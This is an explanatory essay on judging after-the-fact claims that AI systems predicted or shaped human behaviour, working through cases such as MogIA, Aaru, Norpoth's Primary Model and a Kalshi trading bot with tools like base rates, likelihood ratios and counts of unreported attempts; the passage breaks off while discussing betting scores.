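# Judging after-the-fact claims that an AI system predicted or shaped human behaviour

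## What an after-the-fact claim is, and why one success proves little

An after-the-fact claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim, made by someone who already knows the outcome, that an AI system predicted or caused it. Most such claims concern human behaviour, such as how people vote, bet, buy or change their minds. After the 2016 US presidential election, the South China Morning Post article *A Terminator of American jobs went unnoticed on Trump's judgment day* credited the AI system MogIA with predicting Donald Trump's victory and added that "it was no fluke". Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in 2026 a start-up founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. The day after the 2016 vote, the data firm Cambridge Analytica (2016) announced that its methods had played an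 "integral part" in Trump's win.

All of these claims may be true, but they would sound much the same if they were false. People could sincerely make the same claims about a program that guessed right, a bettor on a lucky run or a consultancy whose candidate was going to win anyway.

### Prediction claims and influence claims

A prediction claim is that a system's forecast was better than some rival's, and an influence claim is that people acted differently because of the system. The MogIA and Kalshi stories are prediction claims (a bettor profits over the long run only if his forecasts beat the market price, which is itself a kind of collective forecast). Cambridge Analytica's boast is mainly an influence claim, but its press release also makes a prediction claim, quoting the firm's head of product as saying that "our models predicted most of the late movement correctly". An evaluator has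 to judge the two claims separately, because either could be true without the other. For example, the models could have tracked the late swing to Trump perfectly even if the firm's advertisements didn't move a single voter.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) uses the weather to illustrate the difference between predicting an outcome and causing it. A policymaker who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain. Another, who faces a drought and is deciding whether to pay for a rain dance, needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who correctly called an election has shown, at most, that they can predict the result, not that they can influence it.

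In the notation of *Everything Is Prediction*, a predictive model estimates p(y∣x), the probability of an outcome y among cases where someone observes x. An influence claim concerns p(y∣do(x)), the probability of y when someone intervenes to make x happen. Even a very accurate estimate of the first doesn't establish the second without further assumptions or a suitable experiment. For example, The Fiscal Times reported in *An Algorithm With a Solid Track Record Is Predicting a Trump Win* that MogIA's data included online engagement. Clicks on a candidate's posts might predict votes very well because people who have already chosen him like to read about him. In that case, a campaign that bought more clicks would gain no extra votes.

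The two kinds of claim sometimes overlap, because people act on forecasts. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines this problem in medicine. If a model forecasts that certain patients will do badly, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the patients may do badly for that reason and the model will look very accurate. Elections may have a milder version of the problem. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) cites research finding that published forecasts can depress turnout. If many people saw a forecast before they acted, its accuracy alone does not show whether the forecaster foresaw the result or helped to produce it.

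### What a single success can establish

One success is enough to prove some abilities. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later the maintainers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they gave as their reasons that the formal statement is the right one, the code compiles and proves exactly that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof.

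Those checks don't depend on how many earlier attempts failed. A valid proof is still valid after a thousand failed ones, and nobody produces 17 million lines of valid argument by luck. The checks don't require comparison with a rival either. Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and then OpenAI published proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about which algebraic quantities a computer can calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that the two proofs give different bounds. OpenAI's proof gives the weaker bound but still proves the conjecture.

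A checked proof shows that the result is achievable, but not how much help the system had. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI had released in October, most of them from a single prompt. One proof also can't establish how often a system succeeds or how much human steering it usually needs.

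One correct election call is little evidence of skill, because a coin would call a two-candidate race correctly half the time. The system has to be right more often than others would be. Grimmer and colleagues calculated how long it would take to tell, by comparing a forecaster who gets 75% of presidential elections right with a pundit who guesses at random. After one election, the probability that the forecaster is right and the pundit wrong is 0.75 × 0.5, or 37.5%. The pundit is ahead with a probability of 12.5%, and they are tied half the time. The forecaster needs 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of being ahead. A forecaster who is right 95% of the time needs six elections, and one who is right 55% of the time needs 559. These figures are optimistic because they assume that skill never changes and that each election is independent of the last, and because random guessing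 is about the weakest competition one could choose.

A natural reply is that an American presidential election is really some fifty state elections, so that a system which called nearly all of them has a long record after one night. This helps less than it seems to, because a forecaster who misjudges one state tends to misjudge others in the same direction. In a simplified model, Grimmer and colleagues give the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy as

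σ²(1 − ρ)/(N × T) + σ²ρ/T

where N is the number of states, T the number of elections, σ² the variance of a single call (scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong) and ρ the correlation between calls within one election. Adding states shrinks the first term and leaves the second untouched. To take an invented value, if ρ is 0.5 then fifty states in one election give a variance of 0.51σ², which is about what two independent calls would give.

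When enough systems predict a race with two likely winners, at least one will probably be right, and people will write about that one afterwards. In October 2016, a University of Illinois computer model gave Trump a 0% chance of winning. *Donald Trump Has a 0% Chance of Winning the Election* (Dallke, 2016) reported that the model's predictions had historically been about 12% more accurate than those of FiveThirtyEight, the best-known election-forecasting site. If Clinton had won, the admiring articles might have been about that model.

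Influence claims have a different weakness. A voter who saw an advertisement and then switched sides may have switched for some other reason. In the last days of the 2016 campaign, FBI director James Comey released a letter about Clinton's emails. *Polls Got the Election Wrong; Some Analytic Models Got It Right* (Raphael, 2016) mentions speculation among analysts that the letter tilted the race. A voter who moved to Trump that week might have been responding to the letter, an advertisement, both or neither. Even a sincere account from the voter would not settle the question, because people are often poor judges of what changed their minds. So judging an influence claim also means comparing the rate at which people acted in a certain way with the rate at which they would have done so without the system.

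### The basic tools

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen. When Astral Codex Ten tried FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, and its competitor Preseen, FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that US respiratory infections will halve by 2040, and Preseen gave 8.8%. A prediction without a probability, such as "Trump will win", is less informative because the forecaster could be 51% or 99% confident.

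The base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a stated class of comparable cases. Suppose that sitting legislators win re-election 90% of the time (an invented figure). A program that always names the incumbent will then be right in 90% of races, with no information about any of them. A hit rate therefore means little by itself. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where even a perfect record is unimpressive.

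The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 70% chance, another gave it 50%, and it happened. The outcome favours the first forecaster's probability over the second's by 0.70/0.50, or 1.4 to 1. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that the 70% figure was right, and a 90% chance that the 50% figure was, should now raise that 10% to a little over 13%.

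Ratios from independent events multiply, so a long record can become strong evidence, but the evidence builds slowly. If the first forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance and seven happen, matching the forecast, the combined ratio against the 50% forecaster is 1.4⁷ × 0.6³, or about 2.3 to 1.

The same arithmetic puts a ceiling on what anyone could have gained from calling the 2016 election. FiveThirtyEight had put Clinton's chances at around 70%, according to Raphael, which leaves about 30% for Trump. A forecaster who had been completely certain of a Trump victory would therefore beat FiveThirtyEight by 1/0.3, or 3.3 to 1, and nobody could have done better than that. One event can do far more damage than good to a reputation, however. A forecaster who gives an event a 0% chance, and means it, is refuted outright when it happens. (The professor behind the Illinois model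 had spoken of what would happen "if the election were held today", which leaves some room for escape.)

The central idea in judging influence claims is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the AI system. If a woman talked to a campaign's chatbot and then voted for its candidate, the counterfactual is how she would have voted without the conversation. Nobody can observe this, because she voted only once, after the conversation.

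A randomised experiment avoids this problem by comparing groups. In an invented example, researchers randomly assign 1,000 undecided voters to talk to the chatbot and another 1,000 not to. Because chance alone decides who goes in each group, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including what they read in the news. If 530 of the first group and 500 of the second vote for the candidate, the best estimate of the effect is three percentage points, although chance alone could easily produce such a gap in groups of this size. A firm without the second group might announce, accurately, that 530 undecided voters chose its candidate after using its product, even though the best estimate is that about 500 of them would have done so anyway.

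A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text, and its training cutoff is the date at which that text stops. If a model with a cutoff of March 2025 names the winner of an election held in November 2024, it may be repeating a result from its training text, so the answer is not evidence of foresight.

### Who has to judge these claims

Capability evaluators, who test what AI systems can do, have perhaps the most direct interest in these claims. The researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, whom Astral Codex Ten quotes, have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interest. Testing this prediction requires a way to keep lucky calls and unearned credit out of the evidence. Dismissing every success would be just as much of a mistake. Astral Codex Ten believed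 the Kalshi founder, and judged the best bots and the best human forecasters in mid-2026 too close to tell apart with confidence.

Regulators meet these claims when they investigate the firms that make them. In its final letter to Parliament on Cambridge Analytica, the UK Information Commissioner's Office reported evidence that the firm's staff were concerned about their leaders' public statements about the firm's impact (ICO, 2020). Journalists have to decide, often overnight, whether a correct prediction deserves a headline. Buyers, whether campaigns, investment funds or individual subscribers, are paying for the next forecast or campaign, so a past success is useful to them only to the extent that it is likely to be repeated.

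The checks are in roughly the order an evaluator can carry them out. The evaluator first establishes what was claimed, by which system, and when, and then counts the attempts that nobody reported. Next, they compare the success with the base rate and with simple rivals, score the whole record, and find out whether the system faced open questions or replayed past events. For an influence claim, they ask what people would have done without the AI and compare the answer with the results of randomised experiments. If the claim still matters after that, they fix a new test in advance and then decide how much weight to give the claim.

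## Establish what was claimed, by which system, and when

An evaluator starts by reconstructing the forecast as it stood before anyone knew the outcome. Later coverage is unreliable because writers tend to shorten a hedged or ambiguous statement to "AI predicted it". Six items are worth recovering.

| What to recover | What the claim loses without it |
|---|---|
| The exact words | Readers can fit a vague statement to whatever happened. |
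| A date that someone other than the forecaster can confirm | Someone may have written or edited the forecast after the event. |
| The system's version, its prompt and the data it had | Nobody can tell which system earned the credit, or whether the product now on sale is the same one. |
| A probability, or a note that there was only a bare call | Nobody can tell how confident the forecaster was. |
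| The time horizon: how far ahead the forecast was, and by when the event had to happen | A call from the night before looks like one from the spring, and an open-ended prediction can never fail. |
| The rule for deciding whether the forecast came true | The forecaster can choose the reading that succeeded. |

A claim usually cannot be supported if the date or the rule is missing. Other gaps matter less. If the prompt is lost, for example, the forecast can still show that somebody foresaw the event, though not that a particular system did.

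### MogIA

MogIA's prediction for the 2016 election is reliably dated to before the result. Raphael dates it to 28 October, and Mohan (2016) mentioned it in *Raja Mandala*, a newspaper column published on election day, before the count.

The wording is weaker. MogIA's founder, Sanjiv Rai, wrote in a report quoted by The Fiscal Times that "if Trump loses, it will defy the data trend for the first time" in 12 years. The trend was that the candidate with the most online engagement had always won. Rai's sentence describes a pattern and implies a forecast, but gives no probability. If Clinton had won, he could have replied that he had only described the pattern. He also conceded that people engage with tweets they dislike, and that more people used social media in 2016 than at earlier elections. The second concession weakens his evidence, which was that engagement with Trump had passed Barack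 Obama's 2008 peak by 25%, because growth in the number of users might explain that increase by itself.

MogIA's earlier successes are harder to believe. The system had supposedly predicted the previous three presidential elections, starting in 2004. But YouTube opened in 2005 and Twitter in 2006, so a prediction of the 2004 election cannot have used the same data. An otherwise admiring article in Nature World News (2016) noted that the earlier results "haven't been publicly verified", which leaves only one dated prediction.

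Reports can also credit one system with another's results. Sandle's *AI predicted the U.S. elections better than humans* credits MogIA with picking "all of the winners at the Kentucky Derby" and with 79% accuracy on decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. It gives no source for either feat, and neither is among the successes CNBC listed before the election. An evaluator should suspect that other programs achieved them.

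Naming the right chatbot is not enough to establish what it predicted, because its answer can depend on what it was told to read first. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, two weeks before the 2026 midterm elections, which party would win the Senate. When he told them to read the polls and betting markets first, all ten named the Democrats. Without that material, six said the Republicans would keep it. Whichever party won, someone could later have pointed to a chatbot that had predicted the result.

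Different models also give different answers on the same day. Voting Monitor's *Michigan Senate Race 2026* reported on 1 November that chatbots overall leaned slightly towards Abdul El-Sayed, while one version of Grok favoured his opponent by 12.5 points. An evaluator needs the exact model version, the full prompt and any documents the model received.

### Norpoth's Primary Model

Helmut Norpoth, a political scientist at Stony Brook University, forecasts presidential elections with a statistical formula, not an AI system. His Primary Model uses the candidates' results in primary elections and how the two parties tend to alternate in office. He publishes early and gives probabilities, so his forecasts are easy to check on most points, but the rule for deciding whether they came true is a problem.

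In The Hill's *Why a Trump victory in November is a virtual certainty*, Norpoth predicted that Trump would get 52.5% of the two-party vote (counting only votes for the Republican and the Democrat) and gave him an 87% chance of becoming president. He said the forecast was "about the popular vote, not the vote in the Electoral College", though he thought a five-point lead made losing there virtually impossible.

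Trump then won the presidency but lost the popular vote. Clinton's final share of the two-party vote was 51.1%, according to Mind Matters' *Election Models*, so Norpoth had overestimated Trump's share by 3.6 points. *How Accurate Were the Political Science Forecasts of the 2016 Presidential Election?* (Sabato's Crystal Ball, 2016) used the count from a week after the vote and found that Norpoth's error was the largest among ten forecasts by political scientists, though he also made his forecast very early.

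The economist Gary Smith, in Mind Matters' *Presidential Pundits*, objects that Norpoth counted 2016 as a success anyway. Smith is right about the vote share, but Norpoth had also correctly forecast who would be president, even though Trump won by a route that Norpoth had thought nearly impossible.

The primary model was right in five of the six elections from 1996 to 2016, whether all six are judged by the popular vote or by the electoral vote. It gets six only if the rule changes between elections. Norpoth (2016), in *Primary Model Predicts Trump Victory*, credited the model with the popular-vote winner in all five elections since its introduction in 1996. That counts 2000 as a success, because Al Gore won the popular vote but lost the presidency. By the same rule, 2016 is a failure. If the electoral vote is used instead, 2016 is a success and 2000 is a failure.

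For 2020 Norpoth switched to forecasting the electoral vote. He announced this beforehand, which is legitimate, and he rescored the past to match. In Norpoth (2020), *Primary Model Predicts Trump Re-Election*, the model's record is 25 out of 27 elections since 1912, and Mediaite's *Trump Has 91 Percent Chance of Winning Reelection* lists 2000 as one of the two misses. (Twenty-one of the 27 elections were already over when he introduced the model.)

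The new forecast gave Trump a 91% chance of winning and 362 electoral votes to Joe Biden's 176. Norpoth told his university's newspaper that the pandemic and that year's unrest had no bearing on it, because the prediction was "unconditional final". Biden won by 306 to 232, and Norpoth then blamed "a perfect storm" that included the pandemic and the unrest. That was not a fair excuse, because he had already said that neither affected the prediction. The model gave the actual result a 9% chance, while a coin flip would have given it 50%, so the result favours the coin flip by 0.50/0.09, or about 5.6 to 1, though events with a 9% chance do sometimes happen. In 2024 the model gave Kamala Harris a 75% chance, and she lost. It has now picked the electoral-vote winner in five of the eight elections from 1996 to 2024.

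Norpoth's 2016 forecast also came in two versions, so anyone scoring it has to say which one they mean. Stony Brook University's *Trump is Likely Next President, Political Science Professor Predicts* (2016) reported that in February of that year he gave Trump a 97% chance of beating Clinton. According to The Statesman, he forecast that Trump would win 54.7% of the popular vote in that matchup.

### Aaru and the margin of error

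Aaru is a start-up that simulates an electorate with thousands of AI characters, gives each a personality and a news diet, and asks them how they will vote. Semafor's *No people, no problem* (2024) reported in September that Aaru had predicted a New York primary to within 371 votes. The primary had taken place in June, and the article does not cite a dated copy of the forecast.

Semafor then arranged a better test by publishing Aaru's probabilities for the seven closest states on the evening before the presidential election (Chua, 2024, *An AI polling startup makes its predictions for the 2024 US election*). Trump was the favourite in Arizona (73.3%), North Carolina (62.1%) and Georgia (61.8%), and Harris in Michigan (63.3%), Nevada (53.4%), Pennsylvania (52.4%) and Wisconsin (50.9%). Trump won all seven. The next day Aaru's co-founder Cameron Fink told Semafor that the company had done well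 because it was within the margin of error, arguing that "53-47 is not significantly different from 48-52" (*AI polling company defends wrong predictions on the US election*, 2024).

Part of this defence is sound. A forecast that gives Harris a 52.4% chance of winning Pennsylvania also gives her a nearly even chance of losing it. Aaru does better on the likelihood ratio, which uses the probabilities and not just the calls, than on its count of three correct states out of seven. But even if the states were independent, the ratio would favour Aaru over a coin flip by only about 1.4 to 1, mostly because of Arizona.

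The appeal to a margin of error fails. In a poll, this margin measures how far a random sample is likely to stray from the population by chance. For an evenly split sample of n people, it is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), or 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 people. The formula gives 0.1 points for a million AI characters, but Aaru could add characters by running its program for longer, without learning anything more about real voters. Silver Bulletin, Nate Silver's forecasting site, calls the term "meaningless" for AI agents. A margin of error also doesn't apply to a probability of winning, which is already supposed to include the forecaster's uncertainty.

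A near miss doesn't show that a forecaster did well, either. According to Silver Bulletin, on 2 November Aaru gave Harris a 50.5% chance of winning the presidency, compared with 48.2% in Silver's own forecast. Aaru could have claimed a correct call if she had won, and when she lost, Fink pointed to how close the call had been. Because neither result could have counted as a failure, neither could be much evidence of success. Fink also said that AI polling was "still more accurate" than traditional polling, but this election can't support that claim if 53–47 and 48–52 are indistinguishable.

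Aaru did make forecasts that could have failed. It gave two Republican Senate candidates, Tim Sheehy and Deb Fischer, chances of 92.5% and 93.6%. If Sheehy had lost, a 50% forecast would have given that result 6.7 times the probability that Aaru's did (0.5/0.075). Both candidates won, which is to Aaru's credit only to the extent that other forecasters doubted they would. Aaru's vote projections could also have failed. In mid-September it projected that Harris would win the popular vote by 4.2 points, but Trump won it by about 1.5. The company might reasonably say that opinion can move in seven weeks, but it would need to have said beforehand how far.

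A near miss in a close race is therefore as consistent with guessing as with skill. Telling them apart takes many races, a stated range of error, and a comparison with other forecasts made on the same day. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* comes close to meeting these requirements. Verasight, a firm that surveys real people, used OpenAI's model GPT-6-sol to simulate 1,000 voters in each of 14 states, and froze the forecasts five weeks before the vote. The forecasts' root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 8.3 points on the margin between the two parties, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. They had the right winner in nine states, and the averages in ten. Verasight has an interest in this result, and Aaru's method may be better than the one Verasight built, but this kind of test can clearly show when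 a forecast does worse than its rivals.

### Why memory cannot fill the gaps

Hindsight bias makes it risky to fill gaps in the record by asking the people involved what they expected at the time. People who know an outcome tend to overstate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff tested this in a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003). Students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and gave probabilities for four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, a different one for each group, so three of the four were misinformed.

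Students who read a passage without knowing the outcome gave a Gurkha victory a 21.3% chance on average. Those who read the same passage and were told that the Gurkhas had won gave it 38.4%, although the British had actually won. Across four events and six versions of the experiment, being told an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

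Asking people to set their knowledge aside barely helped. In a second experiment, students who knew the supposed outcome were told to answer as if they didn't, but still rated it 9.2 points higher than uninformed students had. In a third, informed students had to guess how uninformed students had answered, and the gap was 8.7 points. The study closest to the problem of AI forecasts concerned President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. People gave probabilities for possible events beforehand and tried to recall them two weeks to six months after the trips. When they believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A founder who sincerely remembers being sure of a prediction may be making the same mistake.

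Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists two failed replications and one successful one, which had 890 participants and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12.

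People may also be able to correct for hindsight bias. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants who had first judged an outcome with hindsight lowered their average estimate from 58.9% to 49.2% when the researchers asked them to judge it as if they didn't know what had happened. An evaluator can't know how large the bias is in any one person, but doesn't need to if there is a dated document.

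### How to prove a date

The best ordinary proof is publication by somebody else. Semafor did this for Aaru, and Cambridge University Press did it for Norpoth when it put his 2016 article online on 12 October, almost four weeks before the vote. A forecaster's own website is weaker evidence because its owner can change it. Aaru has since taken down its forecast page, as Silver Bulletin noted. Public archives such as the Wayback Machine store copies of web pages with the date of capture, which helps if one of them happened to save the page before the event. A third-party registry such as the Open Science Framework is more dependable, since it keeps a dated copy that the author cannot edit. (Full preregistration also fixes the analysis in advance.)

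A forecaster who needs secrecy until the event, perhaps because they are betting on it, can publish a cryptographic hash of the forecast instead of the text. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a text of any length into a string of 64 characters. The same text always produces the same string, and changing one comma produces a completely different one. The forecaster posts the hash somewhere that a third party will date it, then releases the text after the event. Anyone can then recompute the hash, and if it matches the posted one, the text existed when the hash was posted.

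If the forecast is short, the forecaster should add a long random string to the text before hashing it and reveal that string at the end. Otherwise, an outsider could hash "Trump will win" and "Clinton will win" and see which one matches. The method also relies on nobody being able to find two texts with the same hash. It proves only that the text existed, not that an AI system wrote it.

The larger gap is that a hash doesn't show whether the forecaster posted others. For example, a man could write a forecast for each of the 128 (2⁷) ways seven states could split between two candidates, and post each hash from a different account. After the election, he could reveal the forecast that called every state correctly. Its date would be genuine and its text unaltered, but he would have been certain to have a correct forecast whatever happened. Forecasters can make this harder by naming in advance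 the one place where all their hashes will appear and revealing the forecast behind every hash afterwards, though they could still have a second, secret set.

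## Count the attempts that were not reported

Posting 128 forecasts and revealing only one is cheating, but many honest forecasters can produce the same effect if people hear only about the one who was right. An evaluator therefore needs at least a rough idea of how many attempts there were.

Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding by luck. It fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

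1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Someone who flips a coin to call ten two-candidate races has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting them all right. If 710 people do this, the chance that at least one of them gets all ten right is about 50%, and if 5,000 do, it is over 99%. As a rule of thumb, a lucky success stops being surprising once the number of attempts is about as large as 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds by luck.

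Attempts are rarely independent. Forecasters who read the same polls tend to be right or wrong together, so the chance that at least one succeeds by luck is lower than the formula implies. But someone who deliberately spreads his guesses, like the man with 128 forecasts, can guarantee a success.

### From tipsters to random seeds

In one version of a well-known story, which Gromnitsky (2015) quotes from an interview, a dishonest tipster emails 100,000 people about a coming game, telling half that Team A will win and the other half that Team B will. The next week he writes only to the 50,000 who got the correct prediction, and splits them in the same way. After ten weeks, about 98 people have seen him make ten correct predictions in a row, and some of them pay for more, though his next prediction has only a 50% chance of being right. Nothing these people saw was false, but they had no way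 of knowing about the other 99,902 recipients.

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, in *Betting On Math*, writes that he could find no evidence of anyone really committing this fraud. The closest case he found was a 2008 television programme in which the magician Derren Brown sent horse-racing tips to thousands of Britons, until one person was convinced that Brown had a foolproof system. He explained the trick at the end.

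Ellenberg thinks mutual funds offer a legal version of this. An investment company may start several funds privately, open the successful ones to the public and quietly close the rest. *Mutual Fund Incubation* (Evans, 2010) found that funds in this private period outperformed others by 3.5%, adjusted for risk, and that the advantage disappeared once the public could buy them. UVA Darden's *Watch out for fairy tale returns* describes a company that started a dozen or so funds, one of which returned 30%. Investors put more than $2 billion into that fund, which then performed mediocrely. The managers needn't have lied to anyone, and may well have believed in the fund.

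A computer can make far more attempts than a fund company. *Predicting Every Election Since 1916* (Dalvi, 2024) presents 91 lines of code that correctly name the winner of all 28 US presidential elections from 1916 to 2024, using only a list of the main candidates. The code uses a random number generator, which turns a starting number (the seed) into a sequence that looks random but is always the same for that seed. Each number in the sequence picks the winner of one election. The chance that a given seed picks all 28 winners is less than 1 in 268 million, so Dalvi had his computer try seeds until one worked, which took 20 seconds. For 2028, this seed picks whichever of the two candidates comes first in alphabetical order.

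Anyone can run Dalvi's code and confirm that it gets every election right. This check would not expose the trick, because the program contains only the winning seed and no record of the millions that failed.

Dalvi also considers 2,000 pundits with a little real ability, each with a 60% chance of predicting any given election correctly. Any particular pundit has only a 0.2% chance of getting 12 in a row right, but there is a 98.7% chance that at least one of them will. (If they were flipping coins, it would be about 39%.) He admits that real pundits are not independent, since they use much of the same data. Still, a perfect record over 12 elections can easily come from someone who would be expected to get about four of the next ten wrong.

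### Where hidden attempts come from

Attempts with AI systems take little effort, and most are never made public. Some are made by people other than the one making the claim. In September 2026 the investing app Public announced that its users could have AI agents trade on real-world events (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). If thousands of people do this, a few of the agents will probably make remarkable profits by luck, and their owners are the most likely to post about it.

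One person can also make many attempts with one system. The answer can change with the wording of the prompt or the material that comes with it. Six of Wheeler's ten chatbots changed their prediction for the Senate after reading the polls. Even an identical prompt can produce different answers, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot names the Democrats 80% of the time. A user who asks it 20 times has a 99% chance of getting the Republicans at least once, and can keep screenshots of both answers until the votes are in.

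A company whose system forecasts 500 events can advertise only the ten best forecasts. It can also choose, after the event, what counts as success, as Norpoth did when he switched between the popular vote and the electoral vote. Gary Smith, writing in Mind Matters, gives another example from the same model. The original 1996 version used every presidential primary for the elections up to 1948 and only New Hampshire's from 1952 onwards. It gave Obama 50.1% of the vote in 2008, but he won 52.9%. In 2012 Norpoth added South Carolina, which brought the model closer to the 2008 result because Obama had lost the New Hampshire primary and won South Carolina's with 55.4%.

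Smith believes Norpoth made both changes to suit results he already knew, the first because using every primary had stopped working in 1948, and the second because including South Carolina improved the fit for 2008. The first may have a more innocent explanation, since 1952 was the first year New Hampshire's voters could choose directly among the presidential candidates. But three sets of primaries and two definitions of winning already allow six versions of the model. Even if Norpoth had good reasons for his changes, someone who sees only the final version can't tell how many he tried.

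These sources of attempts multiply, so five models, ten prompts and 20 answers to each prompt make 1,000 runs, which a short script could finish in an afternoon. The runs would not be fully independent. If a model gives the same answer 99% of the time, asking it 1,000 times is not much like consulting 1,000 forecasters. An evaluator needs the logs to measure how much the answers varied, and has to guess without them.

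### What selection does to the likelihood ratio

Suppose someone reports that an AI system correctly predicted the winners of ten out of ten two-candidate races. A forecaster who is right 60% of the time has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of doing this, and guessing by coin flip has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰). The likelihood ratio is 6.2 to 1 in favour of the 60% forecaster.

That is correct if there was only one run. If there were 1,000 runs and the owner reported the best, the evidence is only that at least one of them was perfect. The formula gives this a probability of 99.8% for the 60% forecaster and 62.4% for the coin, so the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1.

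| Runs behind the report | Chance of a perfect run with a coin | Chance with a 60% forecaster | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6.2 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 5.9% | 6.1 |
| 100 | 9.3% | 45.5% | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 62.4% | 99.8% | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 1.0 |

Someone who starts with a 10% belief that the system is right 60% of the time, and a 90% belief that it is right only half the time, should raise the first belief to 41% after a single perfect run. If that run was the best of 1,000, they should raise it to only 15%.

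A few unreported attempts weaken the evidence very little. Ten runs barely change the ratio, because coin flips would still be very unlikely to produce a perfect record. The evidence becomes almost worthless only when there are so many runs that coin flips would probably have produced one too. So an evaluator often needs to know only whether there were closer to ten attempts or 10,000.

The table assumes that every run has the same accuracy, which might be roughly true if one company ran one system many times. The calculation is different if 1,000 unrelated systems made one run each and a journalist wrote about the winner. That system's perfect record still favours skill over chance by 6.2 to 1, because the failures of unrelated systems are not evidence about this one. But most systems found this way were unlikely to be skilled to begin with. If one system in 100 is right 60% of the time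 and the rest guess at random with 50% accuracy, a system with a perfect record has only about a 6% chance of being one of the skilled ones.

### Ask how the report came to be made

The evaluator's evidence is a report of a success, so it matters how that report came to exist. The most useful question is probably whether anyone would have heard about the system if it had failed. The answer is yes if the owner had promised beforehand to publish the result, or if a contest organiser was going to publish it anyway. A contest winner is still the best of many entrants, but the number of entrants is known. The answer is probably no if a founder mentions his results at a conference after a very good year.

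The evaluator should then ask the owner how many models, prompts and runs there were, who chose which result to publish, and whether that person already knew the outcome. Asking for the complete logs is better than asking for a number, because people forget failed attempts and many wouldn't count an abandoned prompt as an attempt.

Often nobody can say how many attempts were made. The evaluator can then work out how many would give an even chance of at least one success by luck, and judge whether that many is plausible. For predicting ten coin flips correctly, the number is 710, which a large group of pundits or one person with a script could reach. For 28 flips it is about 186 million, which is far too many for pundits but took Dalvi's computer seconds.

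Evans offers a remedy that doesn't require counting the unreported attempts. He found that the bias in fund returns disappeared when he filtered funds by their age or by the date they received a ticker symbol, the code that identifies a fund to the public. The equivalent for an AI system is to ignore everything it did before its owner publicly named it and to count every forecast from then on. This discards some valid evidence, but it prevents the owner from choosing the system based on results that the evaluator will count.

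### The $35 that became $2 million

The Kalshi story is a harder case because the reported success is so large. If what the founder told Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, is right, the AI multiplied the stake by about 57,000 in seven months, doubling it roughly every two weeks. (Alexander's post calls the gain 100,000-fold, which is too high.) *Better Forecasts, Better Decisions* (Agarwal, 2026) identifies the founder as Theo Summer of Preseen and gives the final sum as roughly $1.9 million. Agarwal's firm led an investment in Preseen, so he is not a neutral source, and he publishes no account records.

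To judge whether Summer was just lucky, an evaluator needs to know how often someone with no special ability would do as well. The mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that if all prices are fair, the chance of ever multiplying a stake by K is at most 1/K.

A price is fair if it matches the probability of the event. For example, a contract that pays $1 if it rains should cost 30 cents when the chance of rain is 30%. People who trade at fair prices neither gain nor lose on average, whatever their strategy, so a large group of accounts that start with $35 each will still hold $35 each on average. This means that at most one account in 100 can grow a hundredfold, to $3,500. If more did, those accounts alone would raise the average above $35, and the others could not offset them because no account can fall below zero. The same limit applies to accounts that reach $3,500 at any point, even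 if they later lose it, because a bettor could stop on reaching that amount, and stopping is just another strategy at fair prices.

The statistician Glenn Shafer bases a testing method on this idea in *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019). Someone who doubts a set of probabilities bets real or imaginary money against them. Their betting score is the amount they end up with divided by the amount they risked. Shafer thinks a score of 5 might deserve attention and a score of 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive.

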